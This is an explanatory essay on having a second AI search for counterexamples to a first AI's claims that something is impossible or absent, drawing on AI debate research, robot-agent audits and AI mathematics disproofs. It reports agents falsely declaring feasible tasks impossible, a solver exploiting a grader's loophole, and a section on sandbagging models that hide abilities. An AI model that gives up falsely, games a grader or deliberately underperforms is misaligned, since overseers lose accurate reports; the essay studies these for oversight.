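# Using a second AI to search for what a first AI says does not exist

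## What a claim of absence is, and how a second AI can test it

A claim of absence says that no object, method or effect of a given kind exists within a given range. Mathematicians make such claims when they conjecture that a rule has no exceptions, and engineers make them when they report that nobody can build a part to a certain tolerance. An AI might likewise answer that a conjecture has no counterexample, that no change to a program will fix a bug, or that a treatment made no difference in the data. These answers are harder to check than a claim to have found something, because the AI has no example to show and can offer only an argument or a list of the places where it looked.

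A second AI can test a claim of absence by looking for the thing that the first AI says does not exist. The AI that makes the claim is the claimant, and whoever tries to refute it is the searcher (a single model, an opponent in a debate or a whole team). The searcher's attempt is a counter-search. A successful counter-search produces a witness, a concrete object that refutes the claim, such as a counterexample, a method that works or an effect that reappears when someone repeats the experiment. A judge (a person, a program or a weaker model) decides whether the witness is genuine. A counter-search that ends without a witness is an empty search.

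### A worked example

The statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 up is a claim of absence, because it means that no such n makes the formula composite. Leonhard Euler mentioned the formula, in the form n² − n + 41, at the end of a short letter to Johann Bernoulli III. Heffernan, Lord and MacHale note in *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* that n² + n + 41 is famous because the values of n from 0 to 39 give forty different primes, from 41 to 1601.

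Suppose a claimant has checked those forty cases and announces that there are no exceptions. A searcher tries one more:

40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681.

This one case disproves the claim, even though forty others fit it, because the claim was about every n. The judge also has much less work to do than the searcher might have had. It only has to multiply 41 by 41, and does not need to know anything about prime numbers in quadratic formulas or how the searcher came to try 40.

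The forty empty trials proved only a narrower claim, that the formula has no composite value from n = 0 to n = 39. Testing can prove absence when a function has a finite set of inputs, because a tester can try them all. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point in response to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The stated range is therefore an essential part of the claim, because the trials are enough evidence for "no exceptions up to 39" but not for "no exceptions".

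The searcher also didn't need to count upwards. If n is a positive multiple of 41, all three terms of n² + n + 41 are divisible by 41, so n = 41 gives 41 × 43 = 1763. More generally, if a polynomial with integer coefficients takes a prime value p at some n, then p also divides its value at n + p, n + 2p and so on, and those values cannot all be p unless the polynomial is constant. MathWorld's *Prime-Generating Polynomial* credits Goldbach with the resulting theorem that no nonconstant polynomial with integer coefficients gives a prime for every integer. A searcher that knew this would have known before trying any numbers that a witness existed, and would have had no reason to give up after forty failures.

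Cut the Knot's *A Formula for Primes* gives another run of this sort, built from factorials. 3! − 2! + 1! is prime, so is 4! − 3! + 2! − 1!, and the pattern continues through 8!. It breaks at 9!, which gives 326,981, or 79 × 4139. The judge again needs just one multiplication to check this, though most people would need a while to find the factors.

### Three kinds of claim

Arithmetic is the friendliest case. How well a counter-search works depends a good deal on what the claimant says is missing.

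Claims of no counterexample come mostly from mathematics and code. The claimant asserts a universal rule, so a single exception is a witness against it. Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, gives this as the reason to use AI search for disproof. He collected more than fifteen counterexamples that GPT Pro found over twelve months to statements in combinatorics, number theory, analysis and other fields. One statement, from a 2009 problem list by Borcea and Brändén, was about expanding certain polynomials into a sum of standard pieces. It proposed that each coefficient in the expansion is at most a fixed multiple of one particular coefficient. The model's witness is a polynomial in five variables for which the rule would require 7125 to be at most 5 × 1281, or 6405. Once a computer has done the expansion, the judge only has to compare two whole numbers.

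This is good evidence that a current model can do the searcher's job on research mathematics. It is indirect evidence about testing an AI's claims, because human mathematicians wrote the statements. The collection also includes only refutations, so we cannot tell from it how often such searches find nothing.

Many designs for machine counterexample search separate searching from checking. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a language model that generates candidates and a separate module that checks them. In *Learning to Disprove* (2026), one trained model proposes a counterexample and another writes a formal proof that it is one. For claims about code, the checker can often just run the program. A single input that gives a wrong value disproves the claim "this function returns the right value on every input". *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) mentions a benchmark, REFUTE, that measures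 whether language models can construct such counterexamples to incorrect programming-contest submissions.

Claims that no method works arise in engineering and research, for example that nothing will make a build pass, that no proof technique can prove a theorem, or that a robot cannot open a drawer. The witness against such a claim is a method that works. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the drawer case. A model whose robot gripper had closed on empty air concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked. The same model completed the task when it had better sensor feedback. The scope of these claims tends to be unclear. "No method" usually means no method with these tools, in this time, at this cost, and if nobody wrote those limits down beforehand, the claimant can reject almost any witness as not the sort of method it meant. The judge also has to try the method more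 than once, because a method can succeed by luck.

Claims of no effect, such as that a drug did not help or that a new training recipe did not change accuracy, come from experiments and data, so a witness against them is statistical. A searcher that analyses one dataset in twenty ways should expect about one analysis to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, even if there is no effect. A difference in a single analysis is therefore only a candidate, and becomes a witness when it appears again in fresh data. The claim's range must also include an effect size, because no finite experiment can exclude an arbitrarily small effect. A claimant that means "no change in the error rate larger than one percentage point" should say so, or a searcher with enough data may "refute" the claim with a difference too small to matter.

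### Where the idea comes from, and three ways to arrange it

In AI safety, the idea goes back to a proposal from OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses answers that people cannot check because the system knows more than they do. It proposes training two agents to debate each other, with a human judging which gave the most useful true information. OpenAI's post announcing the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes the underlying idea as asking the AI, or a separate AI, to point out flaws in any proposed action. The mathematics of two powerful provers arguing before a weaker judge is older. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces it to complexity theory from 1981 onwards.

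Irving and colleagues explained their proposal with a question about where to go on vacation. An agent named Alice answers "Alaska". Someone who sees only that answer cannot tell whether a better one exists. Her answer implies that no destination is better than Alaska, which is a claim of absence. A second agent, Bob, says "Bali", and now the person only has to compare two places, which is much easier than surveying the whole world. If the person can rank any two destinations and Bob is good enough at finding better ones, Alice can win only by naming the best destination at the start.

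But the witness can also be challenged. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The scheme depends on what the three call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical matter. Their experiment did not test it on a claim of absence. Two programs that could both see a handwritten digit took turns revealing its pixels to a classifier, so neither had to search for something that might not exist.

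The debate opponent differs from the other two arrangements in its reward. The game is zero-sum, meaning the opponent gains exactly when the claimant loses, so in principle it has no reason to let a weak claim pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a software example. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second, acting as reviewer, asserts that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The two then narrow the dispute to something a person can look up, such as which version of a library is installed. (How far formal debate protocols can guarantee the right outcome is a separate, harder question.) One drawback is that the opponent is rewarded for persuading the judge, so it earns as much for a convincing false witness as for a true one unless the judge can tell them apart.

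A simpler arrangement is to give the claim to an independent second model with no stake in the result and ask it to find an exception. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did roughly this with 100 conjectures that a group of AI agents had constructed, using automated provers to attempt proofs and refutations independently. This is closer than Sra's collection to a test of what an AI has asserted, though presenting a conjecture as an open problem, as the agents did, is not quite the same as asserting that it is true.

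A red team is assigned to break the claim and, most importantly, has the resources to try. It may have days instead of minutes, a code interpreter, the literature, and perhaps a simulator or a laboratory. It may consist of people, models, or both. In practice the arrangements overlap, since a debate opponent can have tools and a red team may well be one strong model with a lot of compute.

### What the searcher gets to see

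The same searcher may do much better or worse depending on whether it is given the claim alone, the claim with the claimant's argument, or the claim with the full record of what the claimant tried.

The reason to give the second AI only the claim is that the first AI's argument could persuade it to accept a mistake. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one copy of a model writes proofs for olympiad-style problems and another grades them. After enough rounds of revision, the two can settle on a wrong proof that both accept. In one earlier system, the internal grader gave full marks in five separate calls to solutions for 28 of 30 problems, and most of those solutions were completely wrong. The solver had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions, so plausible reasoning was not the only cause. The paper's remedy is to take the doubtful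 step out of the proof and give it and its negation to fresh copies of the model as new problems, without the surrounding context. With Claude 4.6 Opus, the average score rose from 23.8 per cent for a single call to 85.7 per cent for the full system, but that system included several other changes, so removing the context does not account for the whole gain.

Withholding the argument also deprives the searcher of information about where to look. Suppose the claimant in the Euler example had reasoned that no value of n² + n + 41 has a prime factor below 41, and that every value is therefore prime. The premise is true. (For any prime p below 41, the numbers from 0 to 39 cover every remainder on division by p, and all forty values are primes of at least 41, so p never divides the formula.) But the conclusion follows only for values below 41 × 41 = 1681, since a value of 1681 or more could be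 the product of two factors that are each at least 41. A searcher that reads the argument can solve for the n at which the formula first reaches 1681, and get 40 without trying any other values. To show that the claim is false, the searcher must still find this counterexample, because the gap in the argument shows only that the claim is unproved.

The full search record saves the searcher from repeating old work and shows where the claimant stopped. Such extra information can help a great deal. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (2026) describes a search for counterexamples to a conjecture about sending each demand through a network along a single path. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Pro with a Python environment, was given the authors' written analysis of why one known counterexample worked. After about 25 minutes, it returned six more on the same seven-vertex network. That search started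 from a known counterexample, however, whereas a claim of absence comes with a record of failures. Such a record mixes observations ("n = 0 to 39 all gave primes") with conclusions ("the formula always gives primes"), and a searcher that accepts the conclusions may stop where the claimant did.

Builders of theorem provers have run into the same hazard. In *h1* (2026), a model condenses a prover's history for its next attempt. Its instructions forbid it to restate "defeatist reasoning" as fact, or to mention how hard the problem is or whether it is open. These bans suit *h1* because it assumes that every theorem in the set has a proof. A search that tests a claim of absence can't make the equivalent assumption, because the thing it is looking for may really not exist. Long and colleagues let failed attempts guide later exploration, but do not treat them as evidence that a whole class of arguments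 must fail. This rule transfers more easily. Both approaches are design choices, and neither source presents them as measured results. In each new round, Dang and colleagues give the accumulated results to every solver except one, which starts again from the bare problem. A red team could easily copy this safeguard.

How do AI systems come to make false claims of absence, and what conditions must a witness meet to refute one? How strongly does an empty search support a claim of absence? Why is one side's search often harder than the other's, and can a debate compensate for that? What happens if the two models mislead the judge together, or are so alike that both overlook the same thing?

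## How an AI comes to say falsely that something cannot be done or is not there

A false claim of absence can come from a search that was too small or badly run, from a sound measurement followed by a wrong inference, or from a model that could have found the thing but deliberately held back (sandbagging). It helps the second AI to know which of these it faces, because they leave different traces. A poor search leaves cases that nobody tried, or trials that crashed before they tested anything. A wrong inference leaves a sound measurement in the record that doesn't support the conclusion "impossible". A sandbagging model shows an ability elsewhere that it doesn't show here.

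### Searches that tested almost nothing

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research run by the model qwen3.7-max that ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote down a hypothesis and the result that would falsify it, then announced that it was stopping. It had not written or run any experiment code. It didn't claim that the effect was absent, but if somebody had recorded the run as "no effect found", the short run time and missing code would have been enough to reopen the question.

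Even a long record of failures may not show that a task is impossible. In the robot experiments behind *Skeptic*, Sun and colleagues tested five open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) besides Qwen3.8-27B, the model they mainly studied. The five made 5,657 simulated attempts between them at a handful of tasks and never succeeded, while Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 85.6 per cent of its final trials on the same tasks. Program errors ended between 41 and 99 per cent of the five models' attempts, depending on the model.

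A searcher that receives such a record should count only the attempts that really tested the claim, which means leaving out crashes and near-repeats. It may then need no new idea, just a working program and more time. (One of the five models, Devstral Small 2, went wrong in the other direction and took "the program ran to the end" to mean "the robot did the task".)

### Sixty robot tasks and about twenty false claims

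Qwen3.8-27B's mistakes are more instructive, because its programs usually ran and it still gave up on tasks it could do. Sun and colleagues started from an existing protocol, ASPIRE, in which a model learns to program a simulated robot arm. A coordinator gives each task to a worker. The worker reads the instruction and a shared library of lessons from earlier tasks, writes a program, tries it on 15 starting arrangements, and revises it, up to a fixed number of versions. If the worker proposes a reusable lesson, a fresh verifier tries to reproduce it from the description, and the lesson goes into the library if the verifier judges it sound. The same model plays all three roles.

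The finished program is then tested on 50 new arrangements, and its success rate on them is the held-out score. At the end of the list, any task that scored below 80 per cent is attempted again with the full library. One pass through the list is called a campaign, and each campaign builds its own library.

For 60 of the tasks, Sun and colleagues read the worker's report and the coordinator's decision on every attempt that scored below 80 per cent. They counted a claim of impossibility only where the final record included an assertion that a required step could not be done. They did not count explanations that attributed the failure to the budget, chance or a bug. They called a claim false if any configuration they reported reached 80 per cent on the task. Averaged over two campaigns, the original protocol produced impossibility claims on 21 of the 60 tasks. The claim was false on 19.5 of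 those 21, and 14 of those 19.5 were still unsolved at the end of the campaign.

The other 1.5 were almost certainly false as well. Qwen3.8-27B never pushed a plate to the front of the stove or opened a bottom drawer in any campaign. But in a separate experiment, the same model completed these tasks in 90 and 100 per cent of trials respectively after Claude Opus 5.5 had written strategies for it. Opus 5.5 averaged at least 97 per cent under ASPIRE in each of the six groups of ten tasks. One impossible task would have limited its group's average to 90 per cent, so nothing on the list was impossible.

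Sun and colleagues also list eleven refuted claims in detail. Every one concerns a task that reached at least 90 per cent in some campaign. Six of them show the usual mistakes:

| Task | Conclusion in the coordinator's record | What had gone wrong | Best held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the top drawer, then place a bowl | The drawer meets a mechanical stop after 1.9 cm | The gripper had closed on air | 94% |
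| Open the same drawer, then place cream cheese | The same stop blocks this task | The coordinator reused the earlier conclusion, with no failed attempt at this task | 94% |
| Take a bowl from the top drawer | The rim (10.2 cm) is wider than the jaw, so no grasp is possible | The hand had stopped short of the bowl | 90% |
| Put the plate on the stove | The bowl (10.8 cm) is wider than the jaw (8.2 cm) | The coordinator measured the bowl, but the instruction was about the plate | 96% |
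| Put the tomato sauce in the basket | A top-heavy bottle in the far basket is a physical limit | The robot had placed a bottle, but the instruction meant a can | 100% |
| Pick up the bowl beside the cookie box | The success test is stricter than any achievable centring | The agent took its own failed placements for a limit of the test | 100% |

Several of the measurements are correct, but the agent explains them wrongly. The mistake is easy to make because the robot's interface reported that the gripper had finished closing, but not that it had closed on nothing. A searcher can therefore accept the measurement and question the claim that the task cannot be done. If the rim is wider than the jaw, the robot can't span the bowl, but it might still pinch one edge. In another task, with a wide, shallow plate, the original protocol recorded that the grasp was infeasible and that later workers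 facing wide rims could stop after one probe. A different campaign used a rim pinch it had learned on an earlier task and scored 98 per cent on the plate.

Claims like these can also spread. In one campaign a program failed on all 15 development arrangements of a bottle task, and the worker proposed, as a lesson, that a narrow, top-heavy bottle could not go in the basket. The verifier followed the description, failed as well, and judged the lesson sound. It entered the library, the worker on the next task in that scene cited it, and that task scored 0 out of 50. Yet the other campaign under the same protocol scored 88 per cent on the first bottle task. The verifier's check looks like an independent replication. But two failures by the same method can't distinguish an impossible step from one that neither agent has managed, so a counter-search must do something other than repeat the claimant's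 procedure. (The audit nonetheless counts no claims inherited through the library, which sits oddly with this example. It does count three tasks in one campaign that the coordinator closed by carrying over the conclusion from a sibling task.)

### What reduced the false claims

Skeptic changes what the worker sees after a failure and which lessons may enter the library. It does not add a second agent to dispute the worker's claims.

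After each failed run, a program outside the worker's control writes an event log from the robot's joint readings and depth images. For a missed grasp, the log might record that the jaws closed to 4.0 mm, that there was no surface between the finger pads, and that the nearest surface was 2.6 cm further on. Each entry is tagged as a sensor reading or a diagnosis, so the worker can see that "empty close" is an inference and check the evidence for it. The log ends with the observed position of each object, which helps the worker find the unfinished step in a longer task. The new admission rule accepts a lesson only if it passes the verifier and the program behind it succeeded on at least 8 of its 15 development arrangements. The bottle lesson would have been rejected because its program succeeded on none of the 15.

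With both changes, the number of tasks with a false claim fell from 19.5 to 8.5 per campaign, and the number of those tasks that ended unsolved fell from 14 to 4.5. Held-out success on the full set of 80 tasks rose from 63.4 to 78.3 per cent, with the same model and the same limit on program versions.

The admission rule helped the model overturn its false claims on a second attempt, and the log reduced the number of false claims. With the admission rule alone, there were still 16 false claims, but the second attempt reached 80 per cent on eight of those tasks. So the model refuted its own claim about half the time when it tried again with a cleaner library, compared with 5.5 times in 19.5 under the original protocol. Adding the record of each action to the admission rule reduced false claims to 11, and adding the objects' final positions reduced them to 8.5.

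The model made new false claims where the log had gaps. In one Skeptic campaign, a program for a task that required turning off a stove worked on 12 of the 15 development arrangements. The log did not record the angle of the knob. The worker looked at the three failures and concluded that the rotation could not be completed, and the coordinator closed the task. A program from the original protocol had succeeded on the same task in all 50 held-out trials.

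Sun and colleagues removed or rewrote every claim of impossibility in Qwen3.8-27B's library and required workers to try three distinct strategies before declaring a task blocked. On seven tasks where the model had failed every held-out trial, it then succeeded in 9 of 350 trials, all on one task. The workers kept trying small variations of their original approach and kept their original explanation of why it failed. With a library that Opus 5.5 had prepared on the same tasks, the same model succeeded in 342 of 350 trials. That library contained code sketches, so 342 is an upper limit on what better advice alone could do.

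### How close this comes to a test of counter-search

The study is direct evidence about how AI claims of absence fail. An AI claimed that certain methods did not exist, and other runs produced counterexamples in the form of programs that a simulator could score on fresh trials. However, no searcher was instructed to refute a particular claim. The campaigns that overturned the eleven claims were working through their own list of tasks.

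Simply repeating the campaign worked surprisingly well. The second campaign under the original protocol, with the same model, solved the tasks behind six of the eleven claims. Only campaigns with Skeptic got past 80 per cent on the other five. Six out of eleven is not a general success rate for repeats, because the list contains only claims that some campaign refuted. But the result suggests that rerunning the claimant from scratch is a sensible first step, since it takes few resources and no ingenuity.

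The three-strategy rule is the nearest thing in the study to an ordered counter-search, and it nearly failed outright. The library from Opus 5.5 is closer to help from a stronger second model, though Opus 5.5 was solving the tasks rather than contesting the claims. The later discussion of which searcher to choose considers how much of its advantage came from strength and how much from thinking differently. These results also all come from one mid-sized model in simulation.

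In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model as the searcher to check a test set of 263 pairs of tasks, which tests whether AI agents know when to refuse. Each pair has a task that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one in which any action would be unjustified, for example because two records contradict each other. The label "should abstain" is close to a claim of absence, since it implies that no legitimate way to do the task exists. Before admitting a task, Liu and colleagues had a critic from a different model family search for counterexamples to that label. Three human annotators later judged 96, 94 and 98 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed. The critic was one of several filters, so these figures don't measure its effect alone.

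### Where false claims of absence are rare

Claude Opus 5.5's scores imply that every impossibility claim in the robot audit was false, but this is partly because none of the tasks were impossible, so no such claim could have been true. A fairer measure is how often a possible task was called impossible, which was 19.5 times in 60, or about a third. Other studies have found rates close to zero.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 planning problems, such as stacking blocks, moving parcels between cities and assigning patients to hospital beds. Ten had no solution. The model could return a plan or declare the problem unsolvable. A formal description of each problem, hidden from the model, determined whether a plan existed and whether each step was allowed. The paper tested nine ways of prompting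 or running each model, for a total of 1,440 runs on solvable problems and 360 on unsolvable ones.

Only 1 of the 1,440 cases produced a false claim that no plan existed. But the models recognised just 32 of the 360 unsolvable cases. A declaration of "unsolvable" was therefore right 32 times out of 33, and a searcher sent to refute these declarations would almost always have found nothing. The cases the models recognised were also easy ones. In the version where they had to answer without interacting with the simulated world, 13 of the 22 correct declarations came from a single problem, in which neither robot gripper could ever pick up a ball.

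*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found the same tendency to attempt an answer in Countdown puzzles, where the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. Error rates rose sharply as the puzzles got harder, and models of every size kept answering puzzles that were beyond their ability instead of refusing.

Those planning results come from older models (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, in larger and smaller versions) that do not reason at length before answering. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems they had written. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was physically impossible because of a single changed value or assumption, such as a load above the beam's collapse load. The models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve".

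False alarms on the valid versions were rare except from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of the 30 valid problems and each time cited only the difficulty of doing the calculation by hand. These are false claims that something can't be done, made without any attempt to do it, and a reader can recognize them by the stated reason. The other 13 models rejected flawed problems 279 times and named the planted flaw in 275 of those replies. When a reply names a flaw, a searcher can check that one contradiction instead of solving the whole problem.

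Models also failed to report absences that they had noticed. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 of 90 flawed problems. According to AI raters and numerical checks, in 11 of the 12 the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem, and still marked the original as solved. When Yang and Wang later replaced the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of 30 flawed problems to rejecting all 30, and Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. However, Opus 4.8 also rejected two valid problems, up from none, and solved 19 of the valid ones instead of 24. One should therefore check what answers a model was allowed to give before treating its rate of "impossible" answers as a fact about the model.

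Tool use shows a similar pattern. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing tools they required, and told the models to stop if a required tool was missing. Nine models wrongly carried on in 23.5 to 73.9 per cent of cases. Pairing a model that plans with another that carries out the plan lowered this to between 2.6 and 19.6 per cent. Cheng and colleagues don't separately report how often the models stopped on tasks they could have done, so the pairs may have judged feasibility better or just stopped more readily.

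Cheng and colleagues tried to make tasks infeasible by removing tools, but some of the tasks could still be done. Three strong models first solved each original task. The researchers then removed whichever tools appeared in every successful run, reasoning that the task could not be done without them. This reasoning was sometimes wrong, because a tool used in every successful run can still have a substitute. Two annotators looked for substitutes among the remaining tools in 283 of the tasks and rejected the infeasible label on 15, about one in twenty. In eight of those, a tool with the same function was still available. For instance, a wiki and a search engine remained after a dictionary was removed. In two others, the user's request already contained the information that the missing tool would have fetched. The other five rejections had no clear reason attached.

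The robot agent gave up on a third of its tasks, while the other models hardly ever gave up. None of these studies isolates the cause, but differences in their settings could have contributed. The robot agent failed repeatedly and had to explain its failures. It could then close the task, and its explanation could affect later tasks. In the planning study, the model rarely had a string of failures to explain. Most episodes asked for a single answer, before the model had failed at anything. In the interactive episodes, one illegal move ended the episode, and about two thirds of those on solvable problems ended that way.

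The available information also differed. A planning or mechanics problem states everything needed to settle it, but the robot agent had to learn the limits of its world from partial sensor readings, so a missed grasp and a jammed drawer could look the same. The difference in models is a less convincing explanation, since false alarms were also rare among the recent models that Yang and Wang tested.

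On this reading, we should expect agents to falsely say that something is impossible or missing mainly when they work for a long time, see only part of what happened, and are free to stop. An AI that reports after days of experiments that no method works is in much the same position as the robot agent. It is therefore more useful to have a second AI search for a working method in that case than when an AI quickly answers "unsolvable" to a planning puzzle.

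### Holding back on purpose

Sandbagging differs from the errors so far because the AI could have produced the counterexample to its own claim. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models they had trained to underperform could keep abilities hidden during training meant to bring them out. The frontier models they audited did not do this spontaneously, although some reasoned about it when they had enough information about their own training.

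There is thus no evidence here that current models deliberately make false claims of absence in ordinary use. If one did, its account of the search would be unreliable, because that account might also be deceptive. The searcher should work from records that the claimant cannot edit, such as execution logs kept by the surrounding system (as in Skeptic), and should compare the failed task with others that require the same skill. If a model easily writes a certain kind of program in one project but reports in another that nobody can write it, there is reason to doubt the report.

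This trace is weak evidence on its own, because honest models also perform unevenly. In the robot study, eleven of the 60 tasks still averaged below 80 per cent with Skeptic, but on nine of these the same model scored at least 86 per cent in one of the four campaigns. It found a working program in one run and missed it in another, with no sign that it meant to fail. An overseer who treated every such gap as sandbagging would usually be wrong.

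The searcher can refute the claim without knowing the claimant's motive, because a working method disproves it whatever the claimant intended. (The searcher might also fail on purpose, which is a problem of collusion discussed later.) Motive matters more for what the overseer does next. If the searcher finds a working method and the logs show that the claimant had it and left it out, the claimant's other negative reports on the same subject are also suspect, and the searcher should recheck those first.

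## When a claimed counterexample refutes the claim

A searcher that reports a counterexample can be as wrong as the claimant. Before accepting the refutation, the judge has to check that the object exists, that it meets every condition of the original claim, and that nobody reworded the claim after the search began.

Sra's *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* has three such rules for admitting a counterexample to the collection. The refuted statement must have appeared in public before anyone looked for the counterexample, which excludes statements invented to be refuted. The counterexample must respect all the original hypotheses and quantifiers (phrases such as "for every" and "there exists"). Others must be able to verify it independently, for example by exact arithmetic or with a proof assistant, a program that checks a formal proof step by step.

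These rules suit published conjectures, but an AI's claim of absence usually has no publication date. The overseer should therefore save a dated copy of the claim, including its range, before the searcher starts. This stops the searcher from dropping an awkward condition and the claimant from adding one after seeing the witness. Sra accepts that a modified statement is sometimes more natural, but admits a counterexample to it only if the modified version was also public beforehand. An overseer could treat a claimant's amendments the same way. The amended claim may well be true, but it is a new claim, and the old one is still refuted.

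### Checking a polynomial by hand

The witness in which 7125 exceeds 5 × 1281 is short enough to check in full. It answers Problem 38 on the 2009 list by Borcea and Brändén, and GPT-5 Pro found it in January 2026, so the statement clearly came first. Write S for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. The witness is

p = (5S − 4x₁)(5S − 4x₂)(5S − 4x₃)(5S − 4x₄)(5S − 4x₅).

The judge mostly has to check that the polynomial meets the problem's conditions. It must be symmetric, and it is, because swapping two variables only reorders the factors. Every term must have the same degree, which may not exceed the number of variables. Here every term has degree five, and there are five variables. The first factor is x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 5x₄ + 5x₅, and each of the other four has the coefficient 1 on a different variable, so multiplying them out gives only positive coefficients, as the problem requires.

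The last condition, real stability, means that p is never zero when all the variables have positive imaginary parts. For such variables, each factor also has a positive imaginary part because its coefficients are positive. So no factor is zero, and the product isn't zero either.

Any symmetric polynomial of degree five is a unique combination of Schur polynomials, a standard family with one member for each way of writing 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers. The question in Problem 38 is whether each coefficient in this combination is at most a fixed multiple of the coefficient for 1+1+1+1+1. For 3+2, the multiple is 5, because there are five ways to write the numbers 1 to 5 in a row of three boxes above a row of two so that they increase along each row and down each column.

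Let e₂ be the sum of all products of two different variables, e₃ the sum of all products of three, and so on. Multiplying out the factors gives

p = 625S⁵ + 2000S³e₂ − 1600S²e₃ + 1280Se₄ − 1024e₅.

The Schur polynomial for 3+2 appears five times in S⁵, twice in S³e₂ and nowhere else. The one for 1+1+1+1+1 appears once in each of the five products. The two coefficients are therefore

- for 3+2: 5 × 625 + 2 × 2000 = 7125
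- for 1+1+1+1+1: 625 + 2000 − 1600 + 1280 − 1024 = 1281.

The rule would require 7125 to be at most 6405, so the answer to Problem 38 is no.

Borcea and Brändén posed the problem because a yes would have proved the Permanent-on-Top conjecture, a well-known conjecture about matrices, but a no doesn't disprove it. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture's inequality for matrices of size up to 13, so no degree-five example of this kind could have refuted it. Sra also notes that p leaves two neighbouring problems on the list unanswered. They needed their own polynomials, one of which GPT-5.6 Pro found and Claude Opus 5 corrected eleven days later. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that this year's best-known AI disproof, of the Jacobian conjecture, likewise left the two-dimensional case open.

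Some witnesses don't consist of whole numbers. One in Sra's collection is a 21 × 21 matrix for which nobody has given an exact formula. A small violation of the inequality calculated with rounded decimals might be only rounding error, so the check computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds for each quantity and confirms that the inequality fails for all values within those bounds.

A valid witness refutes a claim of absence, whatever argument supports it. If the claimant supplies a proof and the witness passes every check, the proof contains a mistake. For example, another entry in the collection refutes a statement that a 2026 paper by McSwiggen and Sahi presents as Theorem 2.1.

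### The disputed counterexample to Connes's conjecture

Sra's paper also mentions an allegation that an AI disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture fails to meet the conditions. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, and each group has a von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators built from it. Alain Connes conjectured that no group of a certain kind shares its algebra with a different group, so his conjecture is a claim of absence.

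A group "of a certain kind" here is one that has a rigidity property called property (T) and is ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes". In an ICC group, every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹, where h is any element of the group.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a disproof by an internal version of its Astra model, with a certificate in the proof assistant Lean. Sra writes in a footnote that the disproof is "allegedly" invalid because the AI silently used a group with an infinite centre. The conjecture concerns ICC groups, in which every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. An element of the centre commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself. A group with an infinite centre is therefore not ICC, and a pair of such groups would not refute the conjecture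 even if every other step of the proof were correct. This would be a natural mistake in a search, since an object is often easier to build when a condition is dropped.

But the allegation is probably wrong, and the conjecture is probably false. The best evidence comes from *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T), and had drafted a different counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions start with a commutative group and a second group that acts on it by rearranging its elements. OpenAI made two versions by changing the commutative group, so that one version has elements of order four and the other doesn't. Zhou kept both groups and changed only the action. In each case, both versions have the same algebra, because the algebra doesn't retain the detail that distinguishes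 them.

A judge could begin testing the disputed condition on Zhou's groups with the element (0, 1, 0). The groups contain triples of polynomials, and operations that add any polynomial multiple of a triple's second entry to its first. Conjugating (0, 1, 0) by these operations gives (r, 1, 0) for every polynomial r, so this element has infinitely many conjugates and isn't in the centre. A full proof has to cover every element other than the identity, and Zhou devotes a separate section to it.

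Other support is weaker. Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists the conjecture as disproved, but bases this on OpenAI's result. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher behind the Jacobian counterexample, as saying that Claude Fable solved five of OpenAI's ten problems within a day. Connes's conjecture was one of the five, but Alpöge's statement is a social media post, not a checked proof.

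Against this, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the abstract of a note on 13 September that claims to have found two separate failures in OpenAI's 37,000 lines of Lean code. Its conclusion is that "the conjecture remains open". Even if the note is right about OpenAI's groups, that conclusion doesn't follow unless Zhou's groups fail as well. (Zhou's paper is a preprint, and Lean checked only parts of it, so that remains possible.)

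OpenAI and its critic can both point to Lean code that runs without errors, because Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the file but can't confirm that those definitions mean what the conjecture means. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a related problem with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. A judge therefore has to compare the formal statement with the saved claim, condition by condition, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

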